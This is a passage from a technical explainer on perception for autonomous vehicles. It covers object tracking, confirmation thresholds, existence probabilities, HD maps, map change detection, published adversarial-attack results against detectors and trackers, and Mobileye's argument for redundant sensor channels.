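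Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the kerb and crossing at 1.5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts that she is 2.15 metres from the kerb, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The detector places her at 2.40 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The gain is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36, so the filter moves its estimate 36% of the way from the prediction to the detection, to 2.24 metres. The standard deviation falls to 0.24 metres, lower than that of the prediction or the detection. The same weighting merges distance measurements from a camera and a lidar, but here the prediction replaces one of the measurements. The filter also raises its estimate of her speed a little, because the detection places her further from the kerb than predicted.

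If no detection matches her track, the filter uses the predicted state as the updated one, as *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) specifies for an object that every camera has missed. Engineers call this *coasting*. The track moves on at its last known speed while its uncertainty grows. If the speed is uncertain by 0.3 metres per second, one second of coasting adds about 0.3 metres of error. If the pedestrian stops abruptly at the start of the gap, the track is 1.5 metres off after a second. *CDKF-Track* (2026) identifies fixed motion models as a limitation of many current trackers because real objects often move in more complex ways.

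A designer also has to set R, which affects how much weight the filter gives each new detection. A small R makes the track follow each new box closely, including the bad ones. A large R smooths out bad boxes but makes the track react late when a pedestrian turns.

### Matching detections to tracks

Matching uses the same gating and one-to-one pairing as object-level fusion. Trackers commonly use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch may depend on the distance between the detection and the predicted position, or on how much their boxes overlap. Some trackers also compare appearance, such as the color of a coat, to keep each track on the same person.

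Crowds make matching harder. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers the same lidar detections of pedestrians around a mobile robot and checked whether each tracker could follow a person for one second under one identity. When the nearest neighbour was 30 to 40 centimetres away instead of 70 to 80, failures rose by 2.3 percentage points for one tracker and as much as 13.5 for another. A tracker that mixes up two people may still list the right number of pedestrians, but it can assign someone about to step into the road the speed of someone standing still.

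A track can also break when the detector changes an object's class. The *multi_object_tracker* in Autoware, an open-source package of self-driving software, runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model side by side, so the track survives if the detector switches between the two classes. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 instead discarded her motion history whenever it reclassified her.

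Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, for example from lidar, radar and a camera-lidar combination, so it can perform object-level fusion itself. If the lidar detector misses a cyclist but the radar detector finds him, the radar detection still updates the cyclist's track.

### Hit count and reserved age

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe two thresholds that determine when a tracker accepts and drops an object. The *hit count* is the number of frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker accepts it. The *reserved age* is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps an object that the detector no longer finds. They cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for the hit count and 2 seconds for the reserved age, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second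 (72 km/h) covers 4 metres while its tracker confirms a new object and 40 metres before the tracker drops a lost one.

Both thresholds are a form of voting across frames instead of sensors. The tracker accepts a new object only if it is detected in six frames out of six, but keeps an established one if it is detected in just one frame out of sixty. It is therefore strict about false alarms at first and lenient afterwards. If a detector raises a false alarm at a given spot in 1% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of six in a row is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. But once the tracker accepts an object, real or not, it keeps it for at least two seconds.

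Deployed systems usually choose smaller values, according to Jia and colleagues. By default, Autoware's tracker drops a track after one second, and Autoware's *radar object tracker* publishes an object after three measurements. In Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example, the tracker kept the track for nine frames, or 0.9 seconds at ten frames a second.

Confirmation costs little when the detector sees the object well and a great deal when it doesn't. Suppose the tracker wants n detections in a row, the detector finds the object in a share p of frames, and frames are independent. To get n in a row, the detector first has to get n − 1 in a row and then succeed once more. If it fails at that point, the count starts again from zero. The average number of frames needed, E(n), therefore follows the rule

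E(n) = (E(n − 1) + 1) / p, with E(0) = 0

For p = 0.5, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and finally 126 frames.

| Share of frames in which the detector finds the object | Average frames for three in a row | Average frames for six in a row | Time for six in a row, at 30 frames a second | Distance covered at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 90% | 3.7 | 8.8 | 0.3 s | 6 m |
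| 70% | 6.4 | 25 | 0.8 s | 17 m |
| 50% | 14 | 126 | 4.2 s | 84 m |

At 50%, the detector reports the pedestrian 15 times a second, yet the car drives an average of 84 metres before the tracker confirms her. A strict hit count most delays objects that are distant, dark or partly hidden, which are also the ones that most need the tracker to remember earlier detections. A more lenient rule counts detections without resetting after a miss. Six detections then take an average of 12 frames at 50%, or 0.4 seconds, but scattered false alarms can also add up to six more easily. Another option is to confirm a track immediately when the evidence is strong. MathWorks' *trackerJPDA*, a tracker for engineers who use MATLAB, does this if the detection already comes with a known class.

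### How long a track stays useful

Keeping a track for longer after detections stop only helps if the predicted position stays roughly right. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tested this on periods when the detector had lost a pedestrian it had been following. After one second, the best of the seven trackers still reported the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases. The researchers' own tracker did so in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. A version given the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8%, so most of the loss came from poor motion prediction, wrong matches and the decision to stop reporting.

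The five worst trackers did badly mainly because they stopped early in reporting the undetected pedestrian. The researchers had tuned every tracker for a standard benchmark score and let each one keep reporting undetected people only until that score began to fall. Such a score counts a box that has drifted too far as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, so it penalises dropping a pedestrian less than reporting a badly wrong position. For a car, dropping the pedestrian is worse, because its planner can still brake for someone whose reported position is half a metre off, but not for someone the tracker no longer reports.

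The test also required a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 30%, measured as the shared volume divided by the total volume the two boxes cover. A box 60 centimetres wide fails if it is more than about 32 centimetres too far to one side, so many of the failed predictions might still have been good enough to make a car slow down. People on a university campus also walk less predictably than cars drive, so these percentages don't apply directly to road traffic.

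Several trackers kept tracks in the background without publishing them. One of them gave a valid position throughout only about 0.2% of half-second gaps, yet matched the returning pedestrian to her earlier track in 78.9% of cases. Keeping the track doesn't protect the pedestrian during the gap, but it means the tracker doesn't have to confirm her again when she reappears. This matters because, in the highway simulations described earlier, the collisions came after the lost car had reappeared and the controller had treated it as a new one.

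Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados therefore gave their tracker separate time limits for the two kinds of memory. The tracker keeps reporting a pedestrian it no longer detects for 0.5 to 2 seconds, longer if its recent predictions of her movement have been accurate. It keeps her identity in the background for 2.5 seconds if she was moving and 5 seconds if she was standing still.

Computing time also limits tracking. The tracker that was best at bridging gaps processed a median of 2.2 frames a second on a small onboard computer, while a typical spinning lidar produces ten. To keep up with live data, it would have to skip most frames, which would create new gaps.

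### Probability of existence instead of a fixed count

A fixed count gives every miss the same weight, even though a miss is stronger evidence that an object has gone when the road is clear than when a van is blocking the view. Kalman filters don't solve this problem. *Multi-Object Tracking using Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filtering for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) notes that they estimate an object's state well but can hardly model objects appearing and disappearing.

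The alternative is to store, with each track, the probability that its object exists. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *OptiPMB*, do this as follows. A detection sets the probability r of an established track to 1. Before each new frame, the tracker multiplies r by the chance that the object is still in the area, which is 0.99 for cars in their settings for nuScenes. If the detector then misses the object, Bayes' rule gives

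r after the miss = r (1 − d) / (1 − r + r (1 − d))

where d is the chance that the detector would have found the object if it was there. In terms of odds, each miss multiplies the odds of existence by 1 − d. If d is 0.9, a miss cuts the odds to a tenth. If d is only 0.45, it cuts them to just over half.

The tracker adjusts d to the situation by counting the lidar points inside the predicted box. Few points suggest that something is hiding the object. For cars, d is 0.9 when the box contains at least ten points, and it falls steadily to 0.45 when the box is empty. Starting from a fresh detection, these settings give the following probabilities:

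| Misses in a row | Probability that the car exists, if at least ten lidar points fall in its box | Probability that it exists, if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 47% | 95% |
| 3 | 8% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 70% |

The tracker stops reporting an established car when the car's probability of existence drops below 80%. Under this rule alone, the tracker would report the car in plain view through one miss and the hidden car through four. But to get rid of false tracks faster, Ding and colleagues also made the tracker stop reporting any car at its second miss in a row, even a hidden one whose probability is still 95%. The tracker can therefore keep a car's track internally without reporting the car to the planner, which needs that report to brake for it.

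A drawback of the allowance for hidden objects is that it also makes phantoms fade slowly. A phantom's box usually contains few lidar points, because nothing solid is there to reflect the light, and the formula treats a low point count as a sign that the view is blocked.

Ready-made trackers offer this choice. MathWorks lets users base track confirmation and deletion on the probability of existence instead of counts. Autoware lets engineers set whether the tracker relies on the existence probabilities supplied with each stream of detections.

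### Networks with a memory of their own

In tracking by detection, the detector processes each frame without using earlier ones, and it discards candidates with confidence scores below a threshold before they reach the tracker. If a pedestrian's score stays just below the threshold for a whole second, the tracker receives no evidence of the pedestrian during that time.

A network that takes in several frames can add up weak evidence from each. Suppose each frame contains a faint pattern that is three times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is there as when nobody is, and the odds of a pedestrian start at 1 to 99. One frame raises the probability to only about 3%. Five independent frames raise the odds to 3⁵ / 99 ≈ 2.5, or a probability of about 71%, which is enough for a detection that no single frame would have produced.

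One way to build this memory is to keep the bird's-eye-view grid from the previous frame. The software shifts and rotates the old grid to account for the self-driving car's movement, so that a parked car falls in the same cell in both grids. The network then combines the old and new features before it detects objects. A moving object falls in a slightly different cell in each grid, so the network has to learn in training to connect the two. *You Don't Only Look Once* (2021) describes a related early design that feeds a stored memory of objects back into the detector. It detected objects considerably better than a single-frame detector.

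Another way to track objects is to give each one a *query*, a list of learned numbers that represents it and passes from frame to frame. In each new frame, a neural network updates the query using the features that seem to belong to its object. The network uses new queries to look for objects that have just appeared. Ding and colleagues note that such a network learns to match detections to objects during training, so it needs no separate matching step.

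These networks have no reserved age that an engineer can look up or change. How long they keep tracking a hidden object depends on their training on recorded drives, and it may differ between a child behind a parked car and a lorry in fog. Engineers can only find out by testing many such cases.

Some designs get part of the benefit with ordinary trackers by using existing tracks to guide detection. *detection_by_tracker*, another component of Autoware, uses the known size of a tracked object to pick out its lidar points when simple clustering would merge them with a neighbour's or split them up. The *re-Detection module to mitigate tracklet fragmentation* (2026) crops the part of the camera image where a tracked object has just gone missing and runs the detector on it again. Unlike coasting, both methods use current sensor data, so they can detect that a pedestrian has stopped or turned.

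### Misses come in runs, and some objects never appear

Tracking is most useful when a detector's misses are scattered across frames. Two detectors could each score 90% at finding pedestrians frame by frame. One misses each pedestrian in a random tenth of frames. The other always finds nine pedestrians out of ten and never finds the tenth, perhaps because she uses a wheelchair and the training data contained few wheelchairs. A tracker fills in almost all of the first detector's misses but none of the second's.

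Real detectors fall somewhere in between, depending on what causes the misses. Salay and colleagues point out that raindrops and snowflakes change from one lidar scan to the next, so the misses they cause can be close to independent. A car with a poorly reflecting surface, however, has the same problem in every scan.

A tracker is much more likely to drop an object when missed detections tend to repeat. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames and the tracker drops an object after nine misses in a row. If frames are independent, the chance that any given nine frames are all misses is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If the overall miss rate is still 10% but the chance of another miss after the first is 90%, the chance becomes 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or about 4%. Keeping the object until 60 misses in a row (a reserved age of 60 frames) lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10⁶⁰ if frames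 were independent.

For the same reason, the average detection rate is a poor guide to safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, varying the share of frames with a detection and the length of the gaps between detections. Collisions became rarer as the share rose to about 75%, and further increases made no difference. Even with a low share, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a driving dataset, added two measures to its tracking benchmark, the time before the system first detects an object and the longest gap in the object's track, on the grounds that many short breaks may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds.

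Tracking cannot shorten the time before the first detection. A Kalman filter needs a position to start from, and it has none if the detector never reports the woman in the wheelchair. The tracker by Ding and colleagues goes slightly further, because it also models objects that may exist but that the detector has never clearly found. It places them where the detector has produced a weak candidate and discards them if nothing confirms them within one to three frames, so it still depends on some response from the detector. Networks with learned memory can start from even weaker evidence, but if a network has learned to classify a pattern as background, repeating the pattern doesn't help. Only a different sensor or method could then reveal her.

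### What happens when something misleads the detector

Security researchers have created patterns that make a detector overlook an object or report one that isn't there. Most tests of these patterns evaluate only the detector, but Jia and colleagues examined how a tracker changes the results.

Tracking makes it much harder to simply hide an object. With a reserved age of 60 frames, the tracker keeps a car that the detector finds just once in 60 frames, so a pattern that hides the car in the other 59, a success rate of 98.3%, still fails. The best published road test at the time had reached about 70%. At that rate, if each frame were independent, the chance of hiding the car for 60 frames in a row would be about one in two billion. This protection covers only objects that already have a track. Before a track is confirmed, a single miss restarts a strict hit count.

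The same memory can also prolong an error. Jia and colleagues showed this with patterns that corrupted the track itself instead of just hiding the object. On average, the detector had to be wrong in only two or three consecutive frames. With three wrong frames, nearly every attempt succeeded, while hiding the object alone worked at most about 25% of the time. The detector then worked normally again, but after a tenth of a second of bad data, the tracker could keep the false track for its full reserved age of two seconds. Meanwhile, the real object had to be detected enough times to meet the hit count before it got a new track.

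The test used 20 hand-picked, digitally altered video clips, with one camera detector and no other sensor. In a car with lidar, separate lidar detections of the real object might have kept the track in place. Still, the experiment shows that keeping a track in memory longer isn't always safer.

### Cars that remember traffic signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested production cars instead of research software. They used four recent models from best-selling brands, each able to recognise stop signs, speed limit signs or both. They tried three published methods of hiding signs, each in two versions, on five combinations of car and sign, and ran each of the resulting 30 tests three times.

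In 28 of the 30 cases, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, the attack succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patterns tested on detectors they were not designed for.

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory was a major reason. To check, they showed each car an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, and cleared or displayed it only as they passed its position. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. These cars base the memory on location instead of time, which works because signs don't move, but a pedestrian's position from a minute ago would be useless.

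With this kind of memory, one good look at a sign is enough. Someone trying to hide it has to succeed throughout the approach, while someone trying to fake one has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m separate chances for the car to memorise a sign, and the deception succeeds with probability x at each of them, independently. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of inventing a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

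With x = 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and inventing 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to their own measurements of the three hiding methods, average success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. This is the either-of-two rule from the discussion of voting, applied over time. It cuts misses sharply but multiplies false alarms, and the memory then keeps each false alarm until the car has driven past.

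Their results on the four cars only partly fit this explanation. The car that showed no lasting memory resisted all six hiding attempts, while the car whose stop-sign function failed twice had the memory. Something else must therefore have protected at least one car, most likely a detector that differed from the ones the patterns were made for. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential factor and leave the other causes open.

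The test conditions were also unusually favourable to memory. The cars drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, in sunshine. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 30 miles an hour it takes less than 4, which leaves far fewer chances to detect the sign even once.

### When false detections flood the tracker

Because a tracker readily keeps objects it has already established, it is vulnerable to a detector that steadily produces false ones. In *Adversarial Tracking*, a Newcastle University study, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to test whether standard tracking components, such as the Kalman filter and the Hungarian algorithm, could make up for a corrupted camera detector. They combined four trackers with two detectors and altered the images so that the detectors reported many objects that weren't there.

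All the trackers did poorly on the main score, HOTA, which runs from 0 to 100% and measures both how well they find objects and how well they keep track of each one's identity. With the older detector, HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With the newer one, it fell to 25–27%. Changing the detector made a difference of about ten points, compared with only two or three for changing the tracker.

A second score starts at 100% and subtracts the misses, false alarms and identity switches as a percentage of the number of real objects. It fell to −773% in the worst case, which means almost nine errors for every real object. False detections were rare in the first few frames and barely affected the trackers. Once false detections became persistent, they could meet the trackers' consistency requirements just as real objects do.

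The two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, date from 2018 and 2020, and the researchers altered the simulated images directly, without placing anything in a real street. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to how a current robotaxi would perform. The cause is more general. All four trackers took their evidence from a single detector, and a hit count can reject a false alarm that flickers but not one that the same detector repeats frame after frame.

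## High-definition maps as prior knowledge

The production cars that kept stop signs in memory had to detect each sign once before they could store it. A high-definition map, or *HD map*, gives a car this information before its first visit. The map is a stored three-dimensional model of the road, detailed to the centimetre. It serves as a *prior*, which is what the system treats as likely before it processes the current sensor data.

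### What the map contains and how the car finds its place on it

*HD maps* have two main layers, according to *SceneEdited* (2025). A *point cloud map* records the shape of the ground and fixed structures as a dense set of measured points. A *vector map* stores lane lines, kerbs, crossings, signs and signals as labelled lines and shapes. Waymo's maps also include speed limits and distinguish real driveways from the many shop fronts whose roller shutters and dropped kerbs make them look like driveways (Waymo, 2020). The car can then anticipate where another vehicle might pull out.

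To map a new area, Waymo's staff first manually drive a lidar-equipped car down every street. They then turn the data into a labelled map and test it before the fleet uses it. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar three-stage check: formal tests, simulation, and trial drives in which self-driving software uses the map.

The map is only useful if the car knows where it is on it. Satellite positioning can be metres off between tall buildings and fails in tunnels, so Waymo matches live sensor data to the map instead of relying on satellites alone. In a common method, the software starts from a rough position and pairs each live lidar point pᵢ with the nearest map point mᵢ. It then finds the rotation R and shift T that minimise

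Σ |R pᵢ + T − mᵢ|²

With this better position, the software pairs the points again and repeats until the position stops changing. Points on passing cars have no counterpart in the map, so the software ignores pairs that are too far apart. A camera version matches lane lines, poles and signs to the map in the same way.

### Expecting a traffic light

If a car has no map and its camera misses a red light, nothing else tells it to stop. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, addressed this at Google by mapping more than four thousand lights, along with which movements each one controls. Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, describe a more recent system, built for a University of Toronto test car:

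1. The software looks up the mapped lights within camera range.
2. It uses the car's position and the camera calibration to calculate where each light should appear in each image.
3. Separately, a detector searches the whole image for lights and reports their type and colour.
4. The software matches expected lights to detected ones as in object-level fusion, but also rejects pairs of different types.
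5. After a hit count of two frames, the software starts a track for the light at its mapped position.
6. It combines the colours from successive frames with the order in which lights normally change, so one misread frame doesn't turn a red light green.

Earlier systems often searched for a traffic light only around its expected position. This avoids mistaking brake lights for signals, but it misses the light if the map or the car's estimated position is wrong. With the camera from the calibration example, a one-degree error in the car's heading moves the expected position by about 17 pixels, which is about the height of a 1-metre light housing 60 metres away. Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) therefore made the search region depend on how uncertain the map and the car's position were.

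On about 10,000 test images, adding the map cut the Toronto system's average error in locating lights from 1.19 to 0.39 metres. The system identified the lights' colours correctly 92.8% of the time with or without the map, and tracking raised that to 96.0%. The map helped the system tell which light was which, and this matters when a camera can see the signals of two junctions at once.

The Toronto system creates no track for a mapped light that it can't detect. That is sensible if the city has removed the light, but the planner gets no warning when the detector misses a real one. To guard against misses, the software has to report an undetected mapped light to the planner as present, with its colour unknown.

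A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the map is right about a light in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the detector misses 2% of lights. The chance that the light exists and the detector misses it is 0.999 × 0.02, or about 2%, while the chance that the light has gone is 0.1%. After one frame without a detection, there is a 95% chance that the light is still there. If misses were independent, a second such frame would cut this to 29%. But a lorry that blocks the view in one frame usually blocks it in the next, so the car can't safely conclude that the light has gone.

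The car also has to decide early. At 50 km/h, gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 32 metres. The Toronto car's long-range camera detects lights up to 64 metres away, which leaves about 2.3 seconds to find the light before braking has to start. If the car still hasn't found it by then, it should start braking and release the brakes if a green light appears. What it does next depends on the likely cause:

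| What the sensors show | Likely cause | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry or tree in front of the mapped position | The light is hidden | Look for another signal for the same lane, and stop at the line if there is none |
| A housing with no lamp lit | Power failure | Stop, then treat the junction as a four-way stop |
| A clear view, but no housing | The detector missed it, or the city removed it | Prepare to stop, and look for temporary signals or signs |
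| Many mapped objects out of place in the same direction | The car's position is wrong | Slow down and correct the position before using the map again |

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. In December 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco tested this approach. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and so many asked at once that a backlog of requests formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

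### Separating new objects from the background

A map also helps a car detect objects that its detector doesn't recognise. The software compares the live lidar points with the point cloud map and removes those that lie on a mapped surface. The remaining points come from things that weren't there during the mapping drive. *Deep Semantic Segmentation for Automated Driving* (2017) calls this background subtraction and notes that it needs good alignment with the map. If the detector missed a woman in a wheelchair on the road, a cluster of lidar points would still remain where she was.

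The designer has to choose how close to a mapped surface a point must be to count as background. With a tolerance of 30 centimetres, the system may treat a child standing 20 centimetres in front of a wall as part of the wall. If the tolerance is only 5 centimetres, an error slightly larger than that in the car's position makes the entire wall look like a new obstacle.

Another option is to give the detector the map as an extra input. *HDNET* (Yang, Liang and Urtasun, 2020), first presented in 2018, gave a lidar detector the outline of the road and the height of the ground. On a road with a one-degree slope, the surface 70 metres ahead is 1.22 metres higher than at the car, so the detector can't easily tell an object's height above the road unless it knows the ground height.

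The map raised the detector's average precision from 81.8 to 84.2. This score is out of 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms. At 50 to 70 metres, where few lidar points land on an object, it rose by 5.5 points, from 61.0. Within 10 metres the map made no useful difference. Detectors have improved since then, so the gain may be smaller today, but distant objects still return few points.

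### Lane shape when the markings are hidden

Snow or a queue of traffic can hide lane markings. The car can still work out its lane if it can match enough buildings and poles to the map to find its position. It can then tell whether a stopped lorry is in its lane or on the shoulder.

*ReSMap* (2026) describes a system that works out the road layout with the help of stored satellite images, which are less detailed than an HD map. With all the cameras switched off, its score for road layout fell from 54.9 to 40.1 out of 100. MapTracker, which uses only cameras, scored 40.3 with all of them working and lost 99.8% of that score without them. A car using ReSMap might have enough information to follow its lane to a stop after losing its cameras, but stored satellite images can't show whether someone is standing in that lane.

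### When the map outweighs the sensors

An HD map has the same limitation. It shows where pedestrians are more likely to be, such as at crossings, but not where one is now. Using that information carelessly can cause a miss. In the earlier Bayes example, a patch of road contained an object 1% of the time, and a detection by the lidar alone raised the probability to 16%. If the software uses the map to lower the starting probability to 0.1% away from crossings, the same detection raises it to only 2%. With a reporting threshold of 10%, the car would report a pedestrian at the crossing and ignore one a few metres further on, although its lidar detected both equally well.

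If the map sets the starting probability to zero, no sensor evidence can raise it. Some designs effectively do this by deleting every detection outside the mapped road, which *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists as one way to use a map. When Yang and colleagues tried it, average precision fell by 1.1 points instead of rising by 2.4, because the detector couldn't recover from errors in the map.

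A network can also learn to rely too much on a map. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combines live sensing with an ordinary navigation map to work out the road layout, but it sometimes left out parts of the road that the sensors detected and the map lacked. When more than 70% of the map's lines were missing, it did worse than with no map. Randomly removing 10% of the lines during training made it more robust and reduced performance only slightly when the map was complete. Yang and colleagues found that a similar method helps when the map is missing. Without the road outline, a detector always trained with it lost 11.6 points, while one sometimes trained without it lost 0.2.

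Errors in the car's estimated position are harder to contain because they affect everything the map supplies. If the estimate is off by half a metre, so is the expected position of every kerb, lane line and signal. These expected positions are still consistent with one another, so only a comparison with live sensor data can reveal the error. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) points out that heading errors matter most at a distance.

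### Noticing that the road has changed

Maps also go out of date. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, measured how often, using five months of driving data from six North American cities. They divided the streets into squares 30 metres across and counted permanent changes to lanes and crossings. About 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. At any given moment, a car had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being in a changed square. At one square per 30 metres, that is roughly one changed square for every 540 kilometres of city driving. These figures exclude roadworks and other temporary changes. A map can also be wrong from the start. A road edge missing from the map contributed to the crash with a utility pole that led Waymo to recall its software in 2024.

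To detect changes automatically, Lambert and Hays drew the map as it should look from the car's front camera and trained a network to compare the drawing with the real image. Real changes are rare, so they created training examples by editing correct maps, such as by deleting a crossing. Their best version recognised 72% of the frames with a real change and 74% of those without one, compared with an average of 84% on artificial changes. They concluded that the method was not yet accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

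Because changes are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate is a serious problem. If 1 place in 18,000 has changed and the network wrongly flags 26% of the unchanged ones, it raises about 6,500 false alarms for every change it finds. A car that slowed down for each of them would hardly be usable. Combining reports from many cars helps, as long as the cars don't all make the same mistake. Waymo's cars compare the road with the map and upload any differences. In some cases, its mapping staff check these before the fleet receives the update. A car that finds a closed road can also reroute itself immediately.

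More recent networks try to correct the map as well as flag changes. *ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) tested one on real changes. It scored 39.4 out of 100 for lanes and crossings using cameras alone, and 77.7 when it was also given an outdated map. This is weaker evidence that an old map helps than it appears, because most of the old map was still correct and the network could score well by copying it. *ArgoTweak* also scored changed and unchanged elements separately. Versions of the network got about 79 on the unchanged elements but only 10 to 15 on the changed ones, where they also had to recognise that the element had changed. Depending on the version, the network detected changes with an average accuracy of 64% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

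### Stored maps or live maps

Some developers would replace the stored HD map with one the car builds from its sensors as it drives. The main arguments, given in *Mask2Map* (2024), are that nobody has to maintain such a map, it reflects the road as it is now, and the car can drive in new places. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that people have to label and check stored maps by hand, and that the problem of reliably detecting every local change remains unsolved. Its example is a university campus where construction had opened roads that the researchers had no accurate map of.

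Waymo defends stored maps, though Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that some rivals consider them unnecessary. Waymo says the map acts as a memory and is one more input alongside its several kinds of sensor. It says the map is most useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees the onboard computer to focus on what is moving or new.

The measurements support Waymo's point about visibility. A live map depends on the same sensors as the detector, so it tends to be weakest where the detector most needs help. Yang and colleagues compared a stored map with a live one, for which their system estimated the road outline and ground height from the current lidar scan. At 30 to 40 metres, the live map improved detection by 2.5 points and the stored map by 2.9. At 60 to 70 metres, the gains were 1.0 and 6.4 points. Live maps can also be unstable. *Stability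 Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows road edges flickering in and out between frames, which can lead the planner to choose an unsafe path.

Outdated maps matter most if a car can't drive safely without an accurate one. The blog post *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* argues that a car rarely has to drive without one. If one mile in 10,000 has new lane markings, and the car fails on one in 1,000 of those miles, the new markings cause only one failure in 10 million miles. But this assumes that the car detects them. If it missed them on 28% of those miles, the share of changed frames that Lambert and Hays's network missed, it would drive with an undetected map error about once every 36,000 miles. Whether that is dangerous depends on how much weight the software gives the map when it conflicts with the camera images.

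*RTMap* (2025) proposes using both live and stored maps. On a road new to the fleet, a car relies on its live map and offers only basic functions such as lane keeping and emergency braking. Once several cars have driven the road, the system merges their live maps into a stored one. This map shows later cars what the road is like behind obstructions and beyond sensor range, which *RTMap* describes as necessary for driving without supervision in dense city traffic.

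## Do the channels fail independently?

A second sensor, a tracker or a map can make up for a missed detection only if it works in the situations where the detector fails. Mobileye designed its self-driving system to meet this condition, using the separate camera and radar-lidar channels that Weast described. The company argues that because the two channels fail independently, combining two fairly good ones makes the car extremely safe, and that engineers can prove this with a realistic amount of testing.

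### Mobileye's two-channel argument

With the figures that Weast gave, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each channel perceives everything the car needs to know to drive safely.
2. Engineers can test each channel alone and show that it fails dangerously no more than once in 10,000 hours.
3. A failure of one channel doesn't make a failure of the other more likely.
4. The car is in danger only when both channels fail together.
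5. The chance of this in any hour is therefore 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a page on the company's website, contrasts this design with ordinary sensor fusion, in which what Mobileye calls complementary sensors each contribute certain elements of the scene to a single model of the surroundings. Mobileye's two channels each sense everything and build a complete model. To make sure that each channel can drive by itself, the company ran two fleets of test cars, one without radar or lidar and one without cameras, according to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). In the finished car, the camera channel is primary and the radar-lidar channel is its backup. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment.

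Shashua gives two reasons for the design. The first is that it needs less test data. If a system runs for N hours without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/N times an hour. They need some 30,000 failure-free hours to show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours, and 300 million to show one in 100 million. This agrees with Mobileye's estimates of tens of thousands of hours for a separate channel and hundreds of millions for a fused system, which would need that much again after every software update. The second reason is that a car with two complete channels can keep driving safely when one fails, while a fused car would have to stop at once. The design also lets Mobileye sell the camera technology separately as driver assistance.

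Critics mostly question the premise of independence, but the other premises also need care. Only cameras can read the colour of a traffic light, so there is no second channel's failure rate to multiply by when calculating the chance of missing a red light. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the car acts on a detection by either channel, so the false alarms from both add up, as in the either-of-two voting rule.

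The definition of a failure matters too. Weast counts only errors that would make the car break a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which include a minimum distance to the car in front. Missing an object 50 metres off the road doesn't count. This is sensible, but testers have to work out whether each miss would have made the car break a rule.

An earlier Mobileye paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), assumed that two subsystems could fail together up to c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each of three subsystems fails with probability p and the car errs when two of them fail, the chance of an error is at most 3cp². The argument holds if c is 2 or even 10, but it depends on c not being as high as 1,000.

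### How much a small correlation matters

The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how far two channels tend to fail on the same cases. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If both channels fail with probability p, then

chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp

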